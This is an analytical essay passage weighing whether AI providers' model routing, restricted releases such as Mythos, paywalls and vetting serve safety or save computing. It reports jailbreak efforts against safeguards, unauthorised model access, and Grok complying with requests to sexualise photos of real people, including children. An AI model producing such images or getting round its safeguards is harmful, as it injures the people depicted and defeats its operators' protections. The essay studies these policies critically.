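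Many users suspected that OpenAI was saving money by giving them the cheap model. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the day after GPT-5's launch that the router had been broken for part of the day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", and promised to make it clearer which model was answering. Within days he reported that the share of free users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and that of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. At least at first, then, the router gave many people more expensive replies than they had been choosing themselves. In December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatic routing for free users and subscribers to its cheapest plan, and gave them the fast model unless they asked for reasoning. This would have reduced computing use, but it also made replies faster.

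In September 2025 OpenAI began to use routing for safety, saying it would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model regardless of which model the user had chosen. It argued that reasoning models apply its safety guidelines more consistently. Their replies can also cost much more. A 400-token reply preceded by 1,000 tokens of reasoning uses 3.5 times as many output tokens as the reply alone, and on a flat-rate plan OpenAI absorbs the extra cost.

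Subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that some of their messages went to another model and accused OpenAI of secretly downgrading them. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the system switched models one message at a time and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if asked. He also said sensitive messages might go to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for them. The second option might not cost more than GPT-4o, so the cost argument is strongest for messages that went to a reasoning model. Switching one message at a time also saves less than moving the rest of the conversation to a cheaper model would.

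In February 2026 OpenAI introduced a fallback in Codex, its coding tool, that resembled the one Anthropic later used. Requests to GPT-5.3-Codex that looked like hacking went to the older GPT-5.2. OpenAI acknowledged that this would affect some legitimate work and let people regain access by verifying their identity. Developers complained that Codex had moved them to the older model without telling them, and OpenAI said it was working on notices. The older model was probably not much cheaper to run, since it had come out only two months earlier and OpenAI had advertised the new one as 25% faster in Codex.

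OpenAI gave more warning in September, before it released its Astra model. It said Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow, pause or stop a user's task, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*. Pausing a task saves some computing but interrupts long jobs that customers pay well for.

### Checking which model answered

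Customers can check some of this themselves. Anthropic's apps label replies after a fallback, and developers get a record of each model that attempted the request and how many tokens it used. Bricken and colleagues recommend relying on this record rather than the marker for a switch, which doesn't appear when the system sends a later message straight to the fallback model. Developers can compare the record with their bills to see how often they paid for refusals.

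The provider writes these labels and records, so they aren't independent evidence of which model ran. They also don't show whether a model's behaviour has changed. The label "Fable 5" would have been accurate even while Anthropic was secretly weakening answers on AI development. A label also stays accurate if a provider lowers the model's default reasoning effort.

Outsiders can test a service by comparing its answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) sent the same prompts to both and used a statistical test to check whether the answers came from the same distribution. They found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave detectably different answers from the original. Such a difference can come from compression or software settings as well as from substituting another model. Anyone can download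 a trusted copy of Llama, but outsiders can't use this method on Fable because only Anthropic and its hosting partners have a copy.

Customers without a trusted copy of a model can compare its scores over time, but they need a lot of data. Suppose Fable passes 80% of a company's programming tasks and Opus passes 70%. If the provider secretly switched every request from Fable to Opus, the company would need to run about 290 tasks before the switch and 290 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the provider switched only 5% of requests, the pass rate would fall by half a percentage point, and the company would need about 100,000 tasks before and 100,000 after. So a few bad answers are poor evidence of a downgrade, and average scores can stay good even when the provider is downgrading some requests.

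Random tests are even less likely to find a safeguard as narrow as the one for AI development. It affects 0.03% of traffic, so an auditor would need to send about 10,000 ordinary requests for a 95% chance of getting at least one weakened answer, and would probably not recognise it. Asking many questions about the suspected subject would work better, but poor answers might only mean that the model is bad at that subject.

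Partners with access to Mythos 5 could help resolve this, because Mythos 5 has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but lacks some of its safeguards. If both models answered the same questions and only Fable did badly, the safeguards would be the likely cause. To check for restrictions that apply to both models, an auditor would need Anthropic's internal records, including the instructions and settings used for each request.

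## Restricted releases and access by payment or identity

Some companies also restrict powerful models to organisations they have vetted, and others require users to pay or prove who they are. Having fewer users reduces both the chances of misuse and the number of chips the company needs. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, citing the model's hacking skills. Critics, who drew some of their best evidence from Anthropic, suspected that the company lacked the computing capacity to serve the model.

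### The leaked draft and the April announcement

*Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 26 March that Anthropic had accidentally exposed a draft blog post about Mythos by leaving it in an unsecured data store. The draft was the company's first explanation of its plan to restrict access to become public. In it, Anthropic described the model as far ahead of any other at hacking, and planned to give it first to organisations that could use it to strengthen their defences.

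According to The Decoder, Anthropic also wrote that Mythos was "very expensive for us to serve" and that access for developers would expand gradually. The Information quoted the company's plan to make the model "much more efficient before any general release".

The draft is strong evidence that cost mattered, because Anthropic wrote it before anyone had accused the company of hiding a shortage. But the draft was also marketing copy, and a company about to charge a high price has a reason to tell customers that the product is expensive to run.

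When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it said it had no plan to make the model generally available. It gave a different condition for releasing similar models widely. It first needed safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs, and it would try them out on a less risky Opus model. Willison, who quotes the announcement in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, found the security risks credible and the delay reasonable.

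In the model's system card, Anthropic attributed the decision to restrict the release to the large increase in capabilities. It said that its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its safety requirements, had not required the restriction. Anthropic was therefore using its own judgement, which leaves more room for other motives than following a written rule would.

The restricted release, called Project Glasswing, had 12 launch partners, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The model cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Anthropic's Opus models. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits to cover the partners' use.

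### How dangerous the model was

Independent tests support Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, tested the model's ability to attack a simulated company network. A full takeover required 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, doing so in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

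The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, which would cost $2,500 at the normal input price. Roughly one in three attempts succeeds, so each success would cost about $8,300 if attempts used that many tokens. A high price would deter a bored teenager but not a criminal gang expecting a large ransom.

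Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests. Most of them measured how well models develop exploits, which are working attacks on known flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a margin of error from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose launch had not led to a catastrophe, was about three months ahead.

The evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding new flaws was weaker. In May, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 262% above their 2025 average, but this may be only because companies were spending much more on looking for them. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms.

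In May, Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that models' ability to develop exploits was one of the "primary motivations" for the careful release. Lee (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that the company had said its motive was purely safety.

A real danger makes the safety explanation more credible, but a company that was also short of chips would have had two reasons to restrict the model.

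### Who said computing was the reason

Ben Thompson of Stratechery made the opportunity-cost argument about Mythos a few days after the announcement. He thought a wide release would strain Anthropic's capacity most if subscribers on flat-rate plans could use the model. He had no inside information about the decision, and although his argument shows that Anthropic had a motive, it doesn't show that the company acted on it.

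OpenAI used Thompson's argument in a memo to investors that week. Ghaffary reported in *OpenAI tells investors it has computing advantage over Anthropic* that the company claimed 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity for itself in 2025 and estimated Anthropic's at 1.4. OpenAI cited Thompson as its source for the suggestion about Mythos, so the memo adds only an estimate of Anthropic's capacity, made by a company competing with Anthropic for investors' money.

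Anthropic did not directly answer the claim. Quartz (2026) reported that the company referred journalists to a statement about a deal with Google and Broadcom for about 3.5 gigawatts of capacity, starting in 2027. That capacity could not have helped Anthropic serve Mythos in April 2026.

The Financial Times also cited unnamed people who linked the restriction to Anthropic's ability to serve the model reliably. These sources may have known the company's real reasons, but readers can't check how much they knew or what they stood to gain.

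At the end of April the US government raised the same concern when the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 organisations to about 120. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, officials feared misuse and feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many organisations without slowing the government's own use. The National Security Agency was among the users. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reported that the government's AI adviser, David Sacks, was among those who thought Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors.

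Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported an Anthropic spokesperson's reply that "compute is not a constraint". Anthropic had an interest in saying so because it was trying to persuade the government to let it expand. The officials also had an interest, since they wanted fast service for their own agencies and were already in a dispute with the company over military use.

Anthropic's behaviour is better evidence of its motives than its reply. If it had restricted Mythos mainly to save chips, it would have had little reason to press for access for 70 more organisations during a shortage, especially when the White House had given it a good excuse to stop. However, at $125 per million output tokens, the expansion may also have been a profitable use of scarce chips.

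### Why a small pilot settles little

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that Mythos used a tiny fraction of the company's computing. He was defending Anthropic against the charge that it had disguised a computing shortage as caution, but his claim is plausible. In Kahn's figures, computing comes to about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. At that ratio, the full $100 million in credits would have used about $15 million of computing, or 0.6% of what Anthropic spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026.

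But the pilot used little computing because Anthropic let so few people in. Its use doesn't show what a general release would have needed. Suppose all of Anthropic's traffic ran on an Opus model, and a share s of it moved to a new model that takes r times as much computing per token. Relative to before, the computing needed would be:

1 + s·(r − 1)

If prices are proportional to computing, Mythos Preview needed five times as much computing as Opus for the same traffic. Had 30% of traffic moved from Opus to Mythos Preview, Anthropic would have needed 2.2 times as much computing as before to serve customers. Fable 5 launched at twice the price of Opus, so the same shift would have required 1.3 times as much. A company could add 30% more capacity in a few months, but probably not 120%.

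The calculation leaves out new customers attracted by the better model, who would have raised the total. It also assumes that Anthropic would have let people use Mythos as much as they wanted. Anthropic could instead have released it to everyone with tight usage limits, or at a price high enough to discourage most people.

Amodei's statement and the leaked draft can therefore both be true. Serving 50 organisations was easy, and serving everyone would have been very hard.

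### What changed before Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards, to the public. It is hard to infer Anthropic's motive from the release because at least three things had changed since April: Anthropic had built new safeguards, the price was 60% below Mythos Preview's, and the SpaceX data centre had added capacity in May. The safeguards met the condition that Anthropic gave in April. The lower price suggests that Anthropic had also met the condition in the March draft, although it may have accepted a smaller profit margin instead.

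Anthropic said its safeguards had determined the timing of the release. In *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026), Dianne Penn, a product executive, said the company now felt more confident in them. Nolan also reported that Anthropic had confidentially filed for its share sale just over a week before the release, which gave it a reason to show investors a new product.

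The safeguards had passed several tests but were not perfect. Outsiders who were offered rewards found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of trying, but Anthropic disclosed that the AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. Three days after the launch, the US government ordered the suspension described earlier. Anthropic argued that the bypass that prompted the order had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. If the company had been willing to wait as long as safety required, it could have given the institute more time. A wish to release the model soon probably affected the decision. Anthropic partly acknowledged this when it said it had tuned the safeguards cautiously to release the model "both safely and quickly".

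Anthropic's handling of Mythos 5, launched the same day, makes the motives easier to tell apart. Mythos 5 had the same price as Fable 5 and differed only in its lighter safeguards, but Anthropic offered it only to vetted partners. A chip shortage can't explain why the public could use Fable but not Mythos, because a reply from either takes about the same amount of computing. If anything, Fable costs slightly more to run, since Anthropic pays for the extra checks.

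According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the current versions still share a price, and people still have to apply for access to Mythos.

Concern about misuse was therefore enough to keep a model without safeguards from the public in June, even though cost was not a reason to withhold it. The March draft suggests that cost was enough to rule out a general release earlier in the year, even with safeguards. Anthropic most likely had both reasons for restricting the release in April, and either would have been enough. This assumes that Anthropic saw the danger in April much as it did in June, which its early tests of the model make likely.

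### Moving Fable from subscriptions to credits

Anthropic disclosed a second restriction in the same launch. It planned to make subscribers buy credits for Fable 5 from 23 June until it had enough capacity to restore the model to their plans. This change would not have improved safety, because people who bought credits would have got the same model with the same safeguards.

Flat-rate subscribers were expensive to serve. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis that a customer who fully used a $200 plan could get $8,000 worth of Claude tokens at list prices.

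The plan angered users anyway. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Mythos Safeguards Stoke Fears of a ‘Permanent Underclass’* quoted a subscriber to the $200 plan who was using about 2% of the allowance a minute, enough to exhaust it in 50 minutes. Others feared that rich companies would get the best models and everyone else would fall further behind. Gizmodo thought that computing limits were probably at least as important as safety in Anthropic's whole rollout. That fairly describes the plan for subscribers, but not Mythos 5, which nobody could get just by paying more.

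Anthropic later did include Fable in its Max and Ultra plans, where it rations the model through a weekly limit instead of a ban.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September, five months after Mythos Preview, OpenAI announced that it would soon release GPT-6 Astra broadly, but that the model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety policy. Axios reported that only trusted testers would at first get access to the model's strongest hacking abilities.

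OpenAI had told investors that it had more computing than Anthropic, so its adoption of the same restriction makes a shortage a weaker explanation for both companies' decisions. But OpenAI had shortages too. A week earlier, it had brought back five-hour limits for ChatGPT Plus subscribers, partly to manage capacity.

The form of the restriction is better evidence of whether saving computing power was a motive. OpenAI held back one set of abilities and planned to release the rest of the model to everyone. Very few customers need help writing exploits, so withholding that help from the public would have saved OpenAI almost no computing power. Anthropic had withheld all of Mythos Preview, including its ordinary programming abilities, which would have been in great demand.

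Part of that difference comes from timing. By September OpenAI had safeguards that could separate hacking from other uses, whereas in April Anthropic said it had yet to develop good enough ones. A company worried about hacking has to withhold the whole model until it has such safeguards. If it kept withholding the whole model after that, the restriction would start to look like rationing.

OpenAI also had its own reasons to appear careful. Axios noted that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public while trying to reassure governments. Warning that a model has dangerous abilities can also serve as advertising, since investors and customers may take it as a sign that the model is powerful.

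### Grok's paywall

Anthropic and OpenAI did not sell their most dangerous capabilities to every paying customer. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, came much closer to doing so with its chatbot Grok. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok to edit photographs of real people, mostly women and in some cases children, to show them in underwear or sexual poses. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

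On 9 January, X restricted Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers. X later argued that this would help it hold accountable people who broke the law or its rules, because subscribers have to provide payment details.

This argument has some merit, because a name on a bank card is harder to fake than a username, and someone who knows the police could trace them may not make the request. But Grok had been posting its images in reply to named accounts, which X could already suspend. Free users could still make images with Grok's separate app and website, where X's payment rule didn't apply.

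Critics objected that the rule still let paying users generate the images. A spokesperson for the British prime minister called the rule insulting to victims and said it turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. The European Commission said such images were unacceptable whether or not the user had a subscription. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok.

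The paywall does badly on the motive tests as a safety measure. It applied to all images made through Grok on X, including harmless ones, and users could get past it by paying. It also reduced the number of free images xAI had to generate and gave people a reason to subscribe. If the aim was to trace misuse, xAI could have required proof of identity without charging a monthly fee.

On 14 January X announced a block on editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, which applied to subscribers as well. To enforce this rule, the company has to check the content of requests and turn away customers who are willing to pay. The block fits a safety motive much better than the paywall does, although xAI may have been more worried about regulators than about the people in the photographs. xAI kept the paywall on X alongside the block.

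### Identity checks and vetted access

The table compares the restrictions by whether a stranger can get past them with money alone.

| Restriction | Who gets access | Is money enough? | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | Vetted security teams and life scientists | No | Misuse |
| Fable 5 for subscribers, as planned for 23 June | Anyone who buys credits | Yes | Capacity |
| GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking abilities, at first | Trusted testers | No | Misuse |
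| Grok images on X from 9 January | Paying subscribers | Yes | Holding users to account |

Grok's paywall is the only one of these that a company justified by misuse but opened to anyone with a bank card.

Requiring payment leaves a trail that helps investigators after someone misuses a model, unless the attacker used a stolen or prepaid card. An identity check makes the trail more reliable. Companies can also vet applicants to try to prevent misuse, which takes staff time because someone must judge whether each applicant has a good reason to need the model.

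Anthropic now has two vetting programmes for Mythos, one for cybersecurity and one for life sciences. Security teams can also apply through the cybersecurity programme to use advanced hacking abilities on cheaper models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic charges the same price per token for the restricted and unrestricted versions. If the restriction were mainly a way to sell an upgrade, Anthropic would have reason to charge more for the unrestricted version, as the theory of damaged goods predicts.

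The programmes still bring in business. A security company that depends on Mythos has few alternatives, and Anthropic decides which of that company's competitors also get access. Small organisations may struggle to show that they qualify, even when they maintain software that millions of people use. Anthropic's $4 million in donations to open-source security groups under Project Glasswing partly addressed this, but donations don't give independent researchers access to the model.

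Companies can also use identity checks to manage capacity. Anthropic's exemption of verified Ultra subscribers from its five-hour limit has no obvious connection to misuse, whereas OpenAI's identity check for developers who had lost access to GPT-5.3-Codex is more clearly a safety measure.

Vetting an organisation does not mean vetting everyone who works there. Fortune (2026) reported in April that a group had been using Mythos Preview without permission since its release. Anthropic was investigating a report that the group had got in through one of its suppliers. David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access.

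The arithmetic supports Lindner. If 2,000 people have access and each has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 86%. If access expanded from 50 organisations to 120 and the number of people grew in proportion, the chance would be over 99%. The White House therefore had a reasonable security argument against the expansion, in addition to its concern about computing. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries anyway, before it launched Mythos 5.

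Knowing who a user is helps only if the company can also find out what the user did. Since June, Anthropic has by default kept all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from businesses that had previously paid for a service that stored nothing. It said this would help it detect attacks spread over many requests, and promised not to train models on the data. Thompson doubted that the promise would last, because records of real work are valuable for training. Anthropic has since announced a system that runs the checks on data stored by the customer. This answers part of Thompson's objection, and Anthropic would have had little reason to build it if it mainly wanted the data.

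### Keeping rivals from copying the model

Companies may also restrict a model to prevent distillation, which lets a rival build a similar model at a fraction of the cost of developing one independently. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

This motive is separate from the cost of serving the model, because a copier pays for tokens like any other customer. If each of those exchanges had produced 1,000 output tokens at Mythos Preview's price, the copiers would have paid $2 million for the output. Anthropic would have earned money on the sale but lost far more later, when a cheap imitation forced it to lower its prices. Thompson adds that companies running imitations also compete for chips. Preventing copies may therefore let Anthropic rent chips for less.

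Copying is partly a safety problem. Anthropic argues that a copied model could spread dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. The argument is reasonable for hacking and biology, but much weaker when a rival copies a model only to improve its own at ordinary tasks such as making spreadsheets.

Asking whether a company would mind a careful competitor copying its model is one way to separate its safety concerns from its commercial ones. Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude to develop competing models, however good the competitor's safeguards are. Commercial interest explains a rule this broad, which public safety alone would not require, though Anthropic might reply that it can't inspect every competitor's safeguards.

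Project Glasswing would have made copying the model much harder, because Anthropic knew all of its partners and nobody could have opened thousands of fake accounts. But preventing copying is a poor explanation for the whole restriction, because Anthropic ended the restriction after two months. Once Fable 5 was public, anyone could collect its answers on most subjects, with only a classifier and Anthropic's account checks to stop them. Concern about copying may have made a short delay more attractive without being the main reason for it.

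Amodei later presented the delay as a sacrifice. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) describes a post of 21 October in which he listed nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. He said Anthropic had had Mythos-class models since February and had probably given up much of a several-month lead by not releasing them generally until June. He was answering a critic from the advocacy group Encode AI, five days before Anthropic published its filing for investors, so he had strong reasons to present the delay favourably.

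Holding back Mythos was probably a real sacrifice for Anthropic, but a smaller one than it sounds. Anthropic was short of chips, so it could sell customers of its other models the capacity that Mythos would have used. Holding the model back also kept others from copying it for a while. Another of the nine decisions, to turn away firms under Chinese control, lost Anthropic revenue but also excluded some of the companies most likely to copy its models.

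Thompson thinks Anthropic sincerely holds its safety views, and that this is why it so easily adopts policies that also help its business. If he is right, outsiders would learn little by asking whether Anthropic's leaders believe what they say. They would learn more from cases where safety and profit conflict.

Whatever the motive, restricting a model's release protects people only until someone else builds a similar one. Constantin reports that by October Anthropic was saying GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at developing exploits. That gave Project Glasswing's partners about six months from April to fix their software before another developer had a comparable model.
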